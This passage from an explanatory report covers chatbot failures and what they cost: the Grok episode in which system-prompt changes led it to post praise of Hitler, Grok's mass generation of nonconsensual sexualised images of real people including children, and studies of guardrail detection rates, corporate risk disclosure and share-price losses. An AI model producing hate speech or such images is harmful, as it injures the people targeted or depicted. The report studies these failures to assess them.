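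The July posts are harder to explain because xAI had changed Grok's instructions twice within a few days. The first change was deliberate and public. Over the 4 July holiday weekend, xAI told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025). The instruction applied only to substantiated claims, as Fortune (2025) reported, and xAI also told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased.

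xAI said the second change was an accident. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to the software that prepares Grok's input began adding eleven old instructions that xAI had meant to retire. Most look harmless, such as one to reply in the language of the post. Another, not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media, closely matches a prompt that Fortune dates to two months earlier. Musk called the fault "a system prompt regression", according to PC Gamer. Programmers call an update a regression when it makes something worse, often by bringing back an old problem.

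xAI looked for the cause with ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system at a time to see whether its behaviour changes. It blamed three of the instructions, which Willison (2025) reproduces in full:

- Grok should tell it like it is and be "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- It should understand the "tone, context and language of the post" and reflect them in its response.
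- It should reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging, without repeating what the post had already said.

None of these mentions Jews or Hitler. Their effect depended on the posts that Grok was answering, and xAI's explanation implies roughly this sequence:

1. A user mentions Grok in a post, perhaps in the middle of an argument that other people started.
2. The software sends the model the post and its thread, together with the instructions.
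3. If the thread contains hate speech, the instruction to reflect its tone favours a hateful reply.
4. The instruction to be engaging counts against refusing, and the one about causing offence removes a reason to hold back.
5. Grok's reply appears in the thread. If someone asks it to continue, the model has more hate speech to match.

xAI reported that the instructions led Grok to reinforce leanings that users had already triggered, "including any hate speech in the same X thread". A bicycle shop could make a milder version of this mistake. Telling a chatbot to match the customer's tone makes it friendly to friendly customers, but it also invites the chatbot to insult an angry one.

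### How much the users and the model contributed

Some users clearly wanted hateful replies. NPR reported that neo-Nazi accounts goaded Grok into "recommending a second Holocaust" and that other users prompted it to write violent rape narratives. Musk's explanation that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" is incomplete, because Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that Grok produced Nazi references unprompted in some cases. Grok would have produced fewer such posts if users had not provoked it, but it would probably still have produced some.

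The evidence that the old instructions caused the problem is fairly strong. Grok's behaviour deteriorated soon after they appeared, and xAI reported that once it deleted them, the problem no longer occurred in tests simulating the original threads. But xAI gave no figures, and it made other changes at the same time. Its account also does not show that the deliberate change over the holiday weekend was harmless, since both sets of instructions encouraged Grok to offend people for the sake of plain speaking.

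The company also stressed that the update was independent of the underlying language model. The software fault was separate from the model, but the output depended on both. An instruction to be blunt can bring out praise for Hitler only if the model can produce it and its training has not made it refuse. In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, a specialist named Messing considers whether Grok's training text might have become more hateful as X moderated less, but says it is hard to know without seeing the data. A gradual change in the training text would not explain a sudden change in output after one update. Running the same instructions and threads through other companies' models would be a better way to measure how much the model contributed.

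A separate test suggests that a chatbot's instructions strongly influence its answers but do not fully determine them. The New York Times asked Grok political questions under different versions of its prompt. According to The Decoder, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions by 11 July, but Grok still leaned left on social topics such as abortion.

### What xAI reversed, and what it kept

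xAI disabled Grok's replies on X at 3:13 p.m. on 8 July, about 16 hours after the update. Four days after the posts, it apologised for "horrific behavior", and said it had removed the old code, reorganised the system and would publish the new prompt. Publishing a prompt helps outsiders only if it includes everything the model reads. The old instructions had entered through other software, so someone who studied the public version before 8 July could not have found them there.

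xAI's statement also says that it routinely tests each new model, first alone and then with Grok's prompt and tools. It does not explain why those tests missed the update. One possibility is that staff treated it as a change to ordinary software. A safer rule is to repeat the tests whenever anything changes in the text that the model receives, and to include hostile threads among them. xAI did promise additional checks before release.

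xAI only partly reversed the change. It removed the permission to be politically incorrect from the prompt for Grok 3, the model behind the posts. But The Decoder found that the prompt for its successor, Grok 4, contained a similar permission, provided the statements were well supported.

Governments reacted quickly. Poland planned to report xAI to the European Commission, and Turkey blocked some access to Grok, according to Reuters reports that NPR cites. X's chief executive announced her departure that week, but she had reportedly been planning it for months.

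xAI still released Grok 4 a day after the posts, and Musk announced that Tesla's cars would include Grok by the following week, CBS News reported. Tesla's use of Grok is weak evidence of what customers thought, because Musk runs Tesla too. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites better evidence, an estimate that Grok had 83.5 million monthly users in the last quarter of 2025. The estimate does not show how many users Grok would have had without the scandal, and part of the growth may have come from a new feature that caused a worse scandal. Some users asked xAI to bring back "MechaHitler", the name Grok had called itself in July.

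### Sexualised images of real people

In late December 2025, X let users alter pictures with Grok. They soon found that it would turn ordinary photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised images, which then appeared on X. The people pictured had not asked for these images, and some may never have used Grok. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes one lawsuit, by three teenagers in Tennessee, over images that abusers made from a plaintiff's school photographs.

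The Munich publishers were also third parties, but they complained that readers would believe a false statement. An image like this can humiliate someone even if every viewer knows it is fake, so a label or correction does little to repair the harm.

Two organisations estimated how many sexualised images Grok produced. The New York Times (2026) put the number of sexualised images of women at 1.8 million or more, at least 41% of the posts it reviewed. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that studies online abuse, counted images of men, women and children over 11 days. It used an AI-assisted analysis to classify a sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, 12,995 of the sample (65%) were sexualised, which implies a total of about 3 million.

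The Center's estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is less precise because such images made up 0.5% of the total, or only about 100 images in the sample. If the sample was random, chance alone could put the true figure between roughly 18,000 and 28,000, and classification mistakes would add to the uncertainty. Even 18,000 is a very large number for 11 days. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the sample were still accessible on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

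These figures count images, and one person can appear in many of them. They therefore do not establish the claim by two American attorneys general, reported in The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026), that Grok's output victimised millions of people.

### Regulators and the question of blame

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026. Three days later, Ofcom (2026) welcomed X's statement that it had introduced measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people, but continued the investigation. In February it determined that xAI, which developed Grok, was outside its jurisdiction in this case, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), so it is examining X as the platform that deployed the chatbot.

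The measures may not have been enough. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites findings reported by Reuters that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented. In October, Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and complaint handling, and began deciding whether X had met its duties. Ofcom says that if it thinks X has not, it must issue a provisional decision and let the company respond before making a final one. It had announced none by early December.

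The European Union's investigation is also still open. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced it on 26 January. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X had to include Grok because it was either part of the platform or closely connected with it. An EU ban on AI tools for making such images also took effect in early December, though Vergnolle doubts that new rules will help much if regulators do not enforce the existing ones.

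The US states of Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which now owns X and xAI, on 23 November, accusing the companies of misleading consumers about Grok's safeguards. Oregon also alleges that supplying Grok without enough protection against such images itself broke the law on trade practices (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*). The states want injunctions, civil penalties and the return of illegal profits. No court had ruled on the allegations by 2 December. California's attorney general had announced an investigation in January.

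In its reply to the lawsuits, X blamed users, saying that they had deliberately broken its terms and were "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". It said it had acted promptly to tighten those safeguards. In July xAI sued a user it accused of making child sexual abuse material with Grok. Virginia alleges instead that the weakness of the safeguards was "not a failure but a feature" and that the companies removed standard protections to attract users.

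Users who made these images are responsible for them, more clearly than anyone who teased DPD's chatbot, because they harmed someone else. But X's account is hard to reconcile with the millions of images made within days. A few determined people can get round a good safeguard, but that many images suggests that making them took little effort. Harrison Dupré notes that Musk also praised the growth in X's users during the episode. That does not prove that the companies planned it, which the states will have to show if they want to establish intent.

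### Why word filters fail in both directions

The simplest safeguard against offensive text is a list of forbidden words, which is fast and costs little to run but ignores context. In January 2025 the British commentator David Birch asked Virgin Money's chatbot how to merge two ISAs (a type of tax-free savings account) he held with the bank. The chatbot replied "Please don't use words like that" and threatened to end the chat, according to International Business Times' *Virgin Money Forced to Apologize*. Fortune's *Virgin Money chatbot tells off customer* (2025) reported that the word "virgin" had triggered the reply. The bank apologised and said it was working on the problem.

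The same kind of list can miss real abuse. In one reply that NPR quotes, Grok recommended Hitler as the man to deal with "anti-white hate" and ended with the words "every damn time". Antisemites use that phrase to suggest that people with Jewish surnames are behind whatever they object to. These examples show what a filter that forbids "virgin", "Hitler" and common swear words would do, if it treats "damn" as too mild to block:

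| Text | Forbidden word | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A question about savings with Virgin Money | "virgin" | Wrongly blocked |
| A pupil's question about when Hitler came to power | "Hitler" | Wrongly blocked |
| "Every damn time" in reply to a post about someone with a Jewish surname | None | Wrongly allowed |
| DPD's chatbot calling DPD the worst delivery service in the world | None | Allowed, to DPD's embarrassment |

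Adding words to a blocklist would block more abuse but also more honest questions. A classifier that reads the whole conversation can do better because it can distinguish a history lesson from praise. But it still has to recognise allusions, and hateful groups invent new ones.

A parcel company's chatbot has no reason to swear, so DPD could apply a strict list of banned words to its replies with little loss. Applying the same list to customers' messages would cut off people like Beauchamp, who may swear because their parcel is missing and still need an answer. A check on replies also works whether the cause is a troll, a bad instruction or the model itself. xAI described a similar check on 9 July 2025, when it said it had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X. But Grok answers questions about news and history, so its filter has to allow far more than a parcel company's.

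Images are also hard to filter because neither the request nor the picture reliably shows whether the person depicted consented. A company can avoid judging consent by refusing to make explicit images of any real person, which X now says Grok's protections are designed to do. That rule also prevents adults from getting such images of themselves, but this loss is small compared with the harm to people who never consented.

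## RealHarm: what recorded incidents show and whether filters would have caught them

In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 68 conversations from public chatbot failures such as Tay's. They ran ten filters on these conversations to see how many each would have caught, whereas developers often test filters on examples that researchers invent.

### Choosing and labelling the conversations

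The researchers reviewed more than 700 incidents from the AI Incident Database, social media and news websites. They kept an incident only if it met four conditions:

- The system answered text with text, and no human wrote its replies.
- There was credible evidence, such as a convincing screenshot or a statement from the developer.
- The exact conversation, or a large part of it, was public.
- The failure could harm the deployer.

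The researchers then made a corrected version of each conversation. GPT-4o drafted new replies to the same user messages, and they edited the drafts. In one corrected conversation, Meta's BlenderBot is asked who is a terrorist and explains the word instead of naming a Dutch politician.

Each failure got one or more labels from a list of ten categories. Tay's claim that the Holocaust "was made up", for example, counts both as misinformation and as discrimination. Le Jeune and colleagues give these shares in an online summary of the study:

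| Category | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation and fabrication | Inventing a fact or a citation | 33% |
| Interaction disconnect | Ending the chat while the customer still has questions | 12% |
| Operational disruption | Promising a free product after a user manipulates the chatbot | 10% |
| Brand-damaging conduct | Criticising the company's own service | 9% |
| Unsettling interaction | Making invasive personal remarks | 9% |
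| Bias and discrimination | Repeating a stereotype | 8% |
| Criminal conduct | Encouraging theft or fraud | 7% |
| Violence and toxicity | Endorsing violence | 7% |
| Misguidance of vulnerable people | Missing signs that a user is in danger | 5% |

The tenth category, privacy violations, has no figure. The shares add up to 100% even though a conversation can have several labels, so they are probably shares of labels, not of incidents. No category specifically covers off-topic answers.

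The researchers judged that flaws in the model caused 76% of incidents, intentional abuse (someone trying to provoke a failure) caused 15%, and technical faults caused 9%.

### Harm to the deployer

Damage to the deployer's reputation was the main harm in 87% of incidents, legal liability in 11% and financial loss in 2%. Each incident counts only once, under its most serious consequence for the business, so a company that faced both a lawsuit and bad press appears under one heading. Financial loss was the main harm in just two cases. (Two of 68 would be 3%, so the percentages seem to come from a somewhat larger set of incidents.)

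About a fifth of the reputational cases had severe consequences. In many of these, the company took its chatbot offline, as DPD did. Across all incidents, 12% ended in a shutdown, 19% in a fix, and 69% in no change to how the system operated.

### Ten filters on the same conversations

The ten filters work in different ways. OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective score text for abusive content. Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and Granite Guardian are language models trained to recognise unsafe text. LLM Guard combines several detectors, and LangChain's evaluator uses a large commercial model to assess the text. The researchers also switched on prompt injection detectors in the products that included them.

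RealHarm replayed each conversation turn by turn for filters that could follow a conversation, and gave the other filters one message at a time. For comparison, it gave three general-purpose models its categories and asked them to judge whole conversations.

| System | Bad conversations caught, out of 68 | Corrected conversations flagged, out of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | 52 (76%) | 35 (51%) |
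| LangChain evaluator | 47 (69%) | 8 (12%) |
| Lakera | 38 (56%) | 33 (49%) |
| Granite Guardian | 34 (50%) | 17 (25%) |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 (49%) | 1 (1%) |
| Llama Guard with Prompt Guard | 29 (43%) | 12 (18%) |
| Mistral Moderation | 29 (43%) | 19 (28%) |
| ShieldGemma | 24 (35%) | 12 (18%) |
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 (12%) | 0 |
| Perspective | 7 (10%) | 0 |
| *General-purpose models* | | |
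| GPT-4o | 61 (90%) | 5 (7%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 (88%) | 3 (4%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51 (75%) | 2 (3%) |

The last column gives false positive rates calculated the usual way, as false alarms divided by the number of harmless conversations. The paper's rates differ because it divides false alarms by all of a system's alerts, which gives 40% for LLM Guard.

OpenAI Moderation and Perspective raised no false alarms but missed about nine failures in ten. Of the ten filters, LLM Guard caught the most failures, but it also flagged half of the corrected conversations, which would make it hard to use without much adjustment. Azure's service did comparatively well, catching almost half of the failures and raising one false alarm.

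The scoring was generous to filters that read one message at a time. In the original conversations, an alert about the user's message counted as a success, but in the corrected ones, the researchers checked only the chatbot's replies. A filter that reacted to the word "terrorist" in the question to BlenderBot could therefore score a success on the original without risking a false alarm on the corrected version, even though both contain the same question. However, false alarms would probably be rarer in normal use than in this test, because most customers ask about things like deliveries.

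The sample is also small, at 68 conversations, so sampling error alone means Azure's true detection rate could be anywhere from roughly 37% to 60%. Le Jeune and colleagues warn against using RealHarm as a quantitative benchmark.

### Why false statements get through

Le Jeune and colleagues offer three explanations for the low detection rates. Many filters check single messages, while some failures only become apparent over a whole conversation. Generic filters do not include a company's own rules, such as a ban on its chatbot offering discounts. And filters cannot detect a false statement without a reliable source to check it against.

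The last explanation fits the results, because services that look for abusive language did worst and misinformation was the most common failure in the collection. These services can detect an insult from its wording, but they cannot tell from wording that the bicycle shop's 60-day return period was outdated. However, the paper does not break down detection rates by type of failure, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to false statements.

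The general-purpose models got better results, but they could still miss the bicycle shop's error. They were given the whole conversation and a list of what to look for. Their training covered public matters such as Dutch politicians, and may have included news reports about some of these incidents. None of this would supply a small shop's return period, which they would need to recognize the error.

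All four researchers worked for Giskard, which tests AI systems for businesses, so the conclusion that filters are insufficient suits their employer. The company has since entered the filter market. In its launch announcement, Giskard (2026) claims that up to 40% of the requests that generic guardrails block are false positives. The researchers did publish the conversations, so others can repeat the test.

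### Tests of newer filters

Filters have become much better at recognising openly harmful text. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems from 17 developers, including general-purpose models used as filters. None of the three researchers sells guardrails. They tested the systems on 1,100 harmful requests, in categories such as hate speech and self-harm, and 300 harmless ones. The best filter, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, caught 94.9% of the harmful requests and flagged none of the harmless ones. The five leading systems for chatbot replies caught 94 to 96% of the harmful replies. Four of them wrongly flagged 0.3% or less of the harmless replies, and the fifth flagged 6.9%.

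These figures can't be compared directly with RealHarm's, because Waibl and colleagues left out borderline cases. They also did not check whether harmful replies were factually correct, since they consider that outside a filter's job. A filter could therefore rank first in their results and still let through every invented refund policy. They mention a 2025 index that covers hallucination, but it comes from a guardrail vendor whose own products lead most of the categories.

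*DynaGuard* (2025) reports that filters trained for safety also struggle to adapt to custom rules, such as those a company sets for its chatbot. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) tested ten leading language models and five configurable filters on 1,000 conversations and 3,000 sets of rules, asking which rules each conversation had broken. When each rule stood alone, such as a rule that the chatbot must not offer discounts, the best model, GPT-5.5, gave exactly the right list in 54.0% of cases.

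GPT-5.5's score fell to 35.3% when rules had exceptions and conditions, such as a shop allowing discounts on last year's bicycles only if the customer has seen the new price. The score was 12.9% when the rules also used invented concepts that could not have been in any model's training data. The marking is strict, because one missing or extra rule makes the whole list wrong. A company that only needs to decide whether to block a reply could do so without a fully correct list, so the scores probably understate how useful such a filter would be.

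### Why the percentages are not odds

In RealHarm, 87% of recorded failures mainly hurt a company's reputation. Estimating how likely a chatbot is to hurt its owner's reputation would also require knowing how many chatbots had no such failure.

Suppose 1,000 companies each run a chatbot for a year. 200 of the chatbots each mislead a customer about a refund, and ten others each insult someone. Reporters learn of 2% of the misled customers and 60% of the insults.

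| | Companies affected | Incidents in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Customer misled | 200 | 4 |
| Customer insulted | 10 | 6 |
| Neither | 790 | 0 |

Insults make up 60% of the database, although misleading answers were twenty times as common. If every recorded incident embarrassed the company, all the cases in the database would involve reputational harm, but only ten companies in 1,000 would have suffered it.

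Reputational harm is almost certain to be common in such a collection, because a failure usually enters the database after someone has publicised it. RealHarm narrows the selection further by requiring a public transcript, which favours conversations that people found worth sharing. It also rates an incident as "high" impact if major international media covered it, so press attention affects both whether an incident is included and how serious it looks.

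Less visible failures may do more damage in total. Berenstein (2025), writing for Giskard in *RealPerformance, A Dataset of Language Model Business Compliance Issues*, says that security incidents make headlines while AI projects typically fail through subtler performance problems. This is a vendor's impression from its own testing work, but it is plausible because news coverage favors dramatic failures. A company that wants to know how often its chatbot fails would learn more from a random sample of the chatbot's conversations than from any collection of news stories.

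### What companies tell investors

RealHarm records only harm to the deployer. A study from November 2026 asks whether companies' own accounts of AI risk are similarly one-sided. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) have to disclose material risks, meaning those that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, compared these disclosures with incidents involving AI of all kinds, from chatbots to driver assistance:

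1. They gathered 9,001 incidents since 2016 from three public databases and 18,229 filings by 328 companies.
2. Claude Opus 5.5 sorted both the incidents and the risks in the filings into the same 24 types. Its labels agreed closely with a human's in samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages.
3. For the 1,901 incidents with suitable filings before and after, they checked whether the company had disclosed that type of risk beforehand and whether it did so in its next filing.

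In 950 cases, half of the total, the company did not disclose the type of risk before or after the incident. It disclosed it both before and after in 845 cases, only after in 99, and only before in seven.

Disclosure depended heavily on the kind of harm. Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, which include false or misleading information, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation and the concentration of power. Disclosure also depended on who was harmed. The risk was missing from the filings in 41% of incidents that harmed individuals or organisations, 53% for groups and 78% for society as a whole.

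Even when a filing covers a risk, it may not mention the people affected. Allmendinger and colleagues examined the filing passages relevant to 383 incidents involving the safety and limitations of AI systems. For 245 of these incidents, the passages described harm only to the company, such as fines or lost revenue.

An incident can count as disclosed on a very loose match. Bing Chat's hallucinations in long conversations counted because an earlier Microsoft filing contained the sentence "AI algorithms may be flawed." Investors would have learned little about Bing Chat from that sentence, and so would users. Only 23 of the 1,901 incidents led to a revision that referred to the specific incident, product or harm, and companies themselves reported 33.

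Disclosure has improved since the release of ChatGPT. The share of incidents missing from the filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But companies that deployed another firm's system had disclosed the risk beforehand in only 24% of incidents, compared with 58% for companies that had provided the system.

A company that leaves a risk out of its SEC filings has not necessarily broken the law, because one chatbot error may be immaterial to a company as large as Alphabet. The results are also weak evidence about the average business, because five large companies account for 76% of the matched incidents, and private companies such as OpenAI are absent because they do not file with the SEC.

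### What organisations do after an incident

In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) studied responses to AI incidents. They took 9,705 entries from the same three databases, with one news article for each, and had GPT-5-mini extract any response that the article reported. The model found none in 2,803 articles, some of which did not describe an AI incident. It then sorted the responses in 6,893 of the remaining entries into 32 types, assigning up to five to each entry.

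The table gives the lowest and highest share among the three databases. The shares overlap because an entry can contain several responses.

| Reported response | Share of entries with a response |
|---|---|
| Investigating the incident | 30–43% |
| Reporting the incident, for example by publishing findings | 29–42% |
| Action by courts, police or regulators | 34–45% |
| Restricting or switching off the system | 20–25% |
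| Compensation or restrictions on sales | 13–16% |
| Denial or avoidance | 3–4% |

Denial is probably more common than these figures suggest, because a company that ignores a complaint rarely makes the news, unlike one that explicitly denies it. Unannounced repairs are also likely to be missing, while lawsuits and fines attract reporters. The databases also overlap, so some incidents count more than once.

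The labels record what an article reported, including promises the company may not have kept. Two human annotators agreed fairly well with the model's labels in a sample of 300 entries, but individual labels can still be misleading. In one entry, ChatGPT falsely said that a Norwegian man had killed two of his sons. The labelling model classed this as a case in which a company had restricted its system, but the restriction in the article was Apple's suspension of a different product, a tool for summarising news.

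OpenAI reportedly responded by having ChatGPT search current news articles for information. The man asked Norway's data protection authority to fine OpenAI, and the articles that Popchanovska and colleagues examined report no decision. In five entries about lawyers who had cited nonexistent cases, the courts punished the people who used the AI tools, and no article reported a restriction on the tools.

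## What failures cost the company: share prices, customers and insurance

In one case over nonexistent citations, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000, according to Popchanovska and colleagues. Air Canada had to pay Jake Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars. Both sums are negligible for a large company. Losing customers or market value could cost it far more, but these losses are much harder to measure.

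### Measuring a fall in the share price

In *Are companies better off with AI?*, Song, Deng and Wang (2024) examined 120 AI service failures at publicly listed companies. They used an event study, which compares a share price's movement around a piece of news with the movement expected without that news. The difference is called the abnormal return.

The calculation has four steps:

1. Use past prices to estimate the share's beta, which measures how strongly it moves with the market. A share with a beta of 1.2 tends to move 1.2% when the market moves 1%.
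2. Predict the return on the day of the news. If the market falls 1%, the share should fall 1.2%.
3. Subtract the prediction from the actual return. If the share fell 4%, the abnormal return is −4% − (−1.2%) = −2.8%.
4. Multiply by the company's value before the news. For a company worth $10 billion, the abnormal loss is $280 million.

Researchers often add up the abnormal returns over several days, because news can leak early and some investors react late.

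Song and colleagues found that AI failures reduced the value of the companies involved. Small companies lost a larger share of their value than large ones, and more recent failures did more damage. Failures of accuracy had the largest effect, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness. The study's abstract gives no percentages, so the best guide is research on similar events. Méndez-Suárez, Simón-Moya and Muñoz-de Prat (2023), in *Do current regulations prevent unethical AI practices?*, report that earlier studies of corporate scandals generally found short-term losses of about 1 to 2%, or $100 million to $200 million for a $10 billion company.

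The difference between small and large companies may arise partly because the same loss is a larger share of a small company's value. A failure that costs $20 million takes 4% off the value of a $500 million company but 0.02% off that of a $100 billion company. Failures at large companies may also surprise investors less. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Jiang and colleagues finding that share prices react less to an AI incident if the company had disclosed the risk. But eight companies account for 87% of the disclosed incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues counted, so it is hard to separate the effect of disclosure from that of size.

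### Why one company's share price is not enough

Share prices move every day for reasons unrelated to chatbots. Suppose a share's abnormal return typically varies by 1.5 percentage points a day. Over three days, the variation is 1.5 × √3, or about 2.6 points. By the usual statistical standard, a researcher could distinguish a three-day loss from ordinary noise only if it exceeded about 5.1%, or $510 million for the $10 billion company. An event study of a single company would therefore miss the effect of most chatbot failures that reach the news, even if they did cost the company something.

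Averaging many events reduces the noise, so with 120 independent events, an average loss of about 0.5% would be detectable. Comparing types of failure is harder because each group is smaller. If the 120 failures were evenly divided among accuracy, safety, privacy and fairness, the average losses of two groups of 30 would have to differ by about 1.3 percentage points for the difference to be detectable. The finding that accuracy failures cost the most is therefore less certain than the finding that failures cost companies money.

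The sample also leaves out failures that investors never heard about, because these have no date on which to measure a price change.

### What happened to the evidence on cyberattacks

Economists have run event studies on cyberattacks for more than twenty years, and most concluded that attacks reduce a company's value. Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues, in *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, studied 167 incidents at 73 North American companies between 2012 and 2022. The average abnormal return over three days was −0.74%, close to earlier estimates.

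Maréchal and colleagues then corrected for two problems that make such results look more certain than they are. Companies' shares move together, so 100 price changes contain less information than 100 independent ones. Shares also become more volatile around bad news, which makes a large movement less unusual.

The table shows the effect of these corrections on a subset of 126 incidents, where the average abnormal return was −0.84%. The t-statistic measures how far the average lies from zero relative to its uncertainty. Researchers usually want a value below about −2 when the average is negative.

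| Correction | t-statistic |
|---|---|
| None | −2.58 |
| For shares moving together | −2.10 |
| For shares moving together and extra volatility | −1.23 |

The estimated loss from cyberattacks is the same in every row, just under 1%, but after both corrections it could reasonably be due to chance. These data therefore cannot reliably distinguish a loss of that size from no loss.

The first correction grows with the number of companies. Maréchal and colleagues' formula multiplies the uncertainty by √(1 + (n − 1) × r), where n is the number of companies and r is the average correlation between their abnormal returns. They found an average correlation of only 0.012, but with 120 companies that would raise the uncertainty by 56% and shrink a t-statistic of −2.5 to −1.6. The correction may be too strict for incidents on different days, because shares mostly move together on the same day.

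Data breaches did seem to reduce company value, by 1.3% on average. But Maréchal and colleagues compared eleven types of incident, and about one would pass their loosest significance test by chance even if none affected value. The average loss from a breach was $1.9 billion and the median only $105 million, so a few very large companies greatly raise the average.

Event studies of AI failures face the same problems. Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen (2026) explain in *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* that news about AI can also move a whole industry. Many event studies predict a share's return partly from an index of its industry. When Intel announced manufacturing delays in July 2020, its shares fell and its rival AMD's rose. AMD's rise pushed up the index, which made Intel's predicted return too high and its abnormal loss look too large. If bad news about one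 company's AI makes investors doubt its competitors as well, the index falls and the first company's abnormal loss looks too small.

### A 21% loss at five banks

*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) reports a much larger effect. Five American banks and financial firms lost an average of 21.04% after AI incidents, and the financial industry as a whole lost 0.13% over three days.

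A bank worth $100 billion would lose $21 billion at that rate, more than ten times what the earlier research on scandals would suggest. With only five companies, a single bad earnings report that coincided with an incident could change the average greatly. If one company lost 60% for an unrelated reason, it would contribute 12 of the 21 percentage points.

The five firms also had a higher risk of bankruptcy and lower operating cash flow than firms without AI incidents. The incidents may have weakened them, or firms that are already struggling may supervise their software less carefully or lose more value after any bad news. Five cases are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

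McLemore and Mihov (2025), in *AI and Operational Losses*, provide better evidence about banks because they use recorded losses rather than investors' guesses. Their data come from confidential reports that large American banking groups make to their supervisors. Groups that invested more in AI, measured by the number of employees with AI skills, had higher operational losses per dollar of assets, mainly from fraud by outsiders, problems with clients and system failures. The results do not show what a chatbot's wrong answers cost, because the data cover AI of every kind and the groups that invest heavily in it may differ in other ways.

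### Bard and the $100 billion

The best-known share price drop after a chatbot error came on 8 February 2023, when shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell nearly 8% and the company lost about $100 billion in value. Google was preparing to launch Bard, a competitor to ChatGPT. In a promotional video, Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, but a different telescope had taken one almost two decades earlier.

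The market fell about 1.1% that day. With an assumed beta of 1.1, Alphabet should have lost 1.2%, but it lost roughly 6.5 percentage points more than that, an abnormal return of −6.5%. This is too large to be ordinary daily variation, so investors had probably learned something they disliked.

Something other than the telescope error may have caused Alphabet's share price to fall. Microsoft had presented a new version of Bing, built on OpenAI's technology, the day before. Google held an event in Paris on the day of the fall, and many viewers found it disappointing. Investors may have sold Alphabet shares because they thought the company was losing its lead in search. The error could have strengthened that impression, which is why Le Jeune and colleagues say only that it "contributed to" the loss. An event study links a price change to a date, so it can't separate the effect of the error from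 the effects of other events that day.

Even if the error caused the whole fall, that would not show how much a chatbot error would affect the share price of an airline or a clothing shop. Bard's mistake was news about a product that Google's main business might come to depend on. When DPD's chatbot swore at a customer, it gave nobody reason to think that DPD had become worse at delivering parcels.

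Converting such figures into lost customers gives a rough check on them. If a customer brings a company $250 in profit over the years, a loss of $280 million equals losing 1.12 million customers. A wrong answer to one person cannot directly drive away that many, so a fall of that size makes sense only if investors expect a lawsuit, a ban or many similar errors, or if they have overreacted.

### How customers judge the brand

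Experiments can isolate the effect of an error better than share prices can. *When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi, 2021), published in the *Journal of Marketing*, reports eight of them. Participants judged a brand after a harmful mistake by either an algorithm or a person, and were less negative about the brand when an algorithm had made the mistake. Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi attribute this to people seeing an algorithm as less able to plan and act for itself, and so holding it less responsible.

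This leniency depended on the algorithm seeming mechanical. Participants reacted more negatively when it had human features, learned from data, did a subjective task or interacted with customers. Modern support chatbots learn from data and talk to customers, and many have human names, so companies that replace staff with them may get less of this leniency. The finding applies better to a program that miscalculates a bill than to "Sam", Cursor's AI system, which made up a login policy.

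Crolic and colleagues (2022), in *Blame the Bot*, studied real chatbot conversations at a telecommunications company and ran experiments. Customers who arrived angry were less satisfied and rated the company lower when the chatbot seemed human. Human features apparently raised expectations that the chatbot failed to meet. A company could lower this risk by making its complaints chatbot seem less human.

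In *Algorithmic Transference* (2023), Longoni, Cian and Kyung found that people generalise more readily from one AI system's failure to other AI systems than from one person's failure to other people. Customers may therefore forgive the brand for an algorithm's mistake but still refuse to use its chatbot again. The company would then lose some of the savings it expected from the chatbot.

Many callers would otherwise reach a recorded menu rather than a helpful employee, so the menu is a more realistic baseline for judging AI agents. *How does AI agent (vs. IVR system) service failure impact customer purchase*, by Li, Chang and colleagues, compares how failures by AI agents and automated phone menus affect purchases when customers ask about products. It examines the customer's involvement in the exchange as a possible explanation for any difference.

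Purchases reflect a company's losses more directly than opinions do. A study participant who rates an invented company right after reading about it has no contract to cancel and no better alternative to look for. Real customers may be angrier because the error cost them money, or they may stay because switching is a nuisance.

### Refunds and other direct payments

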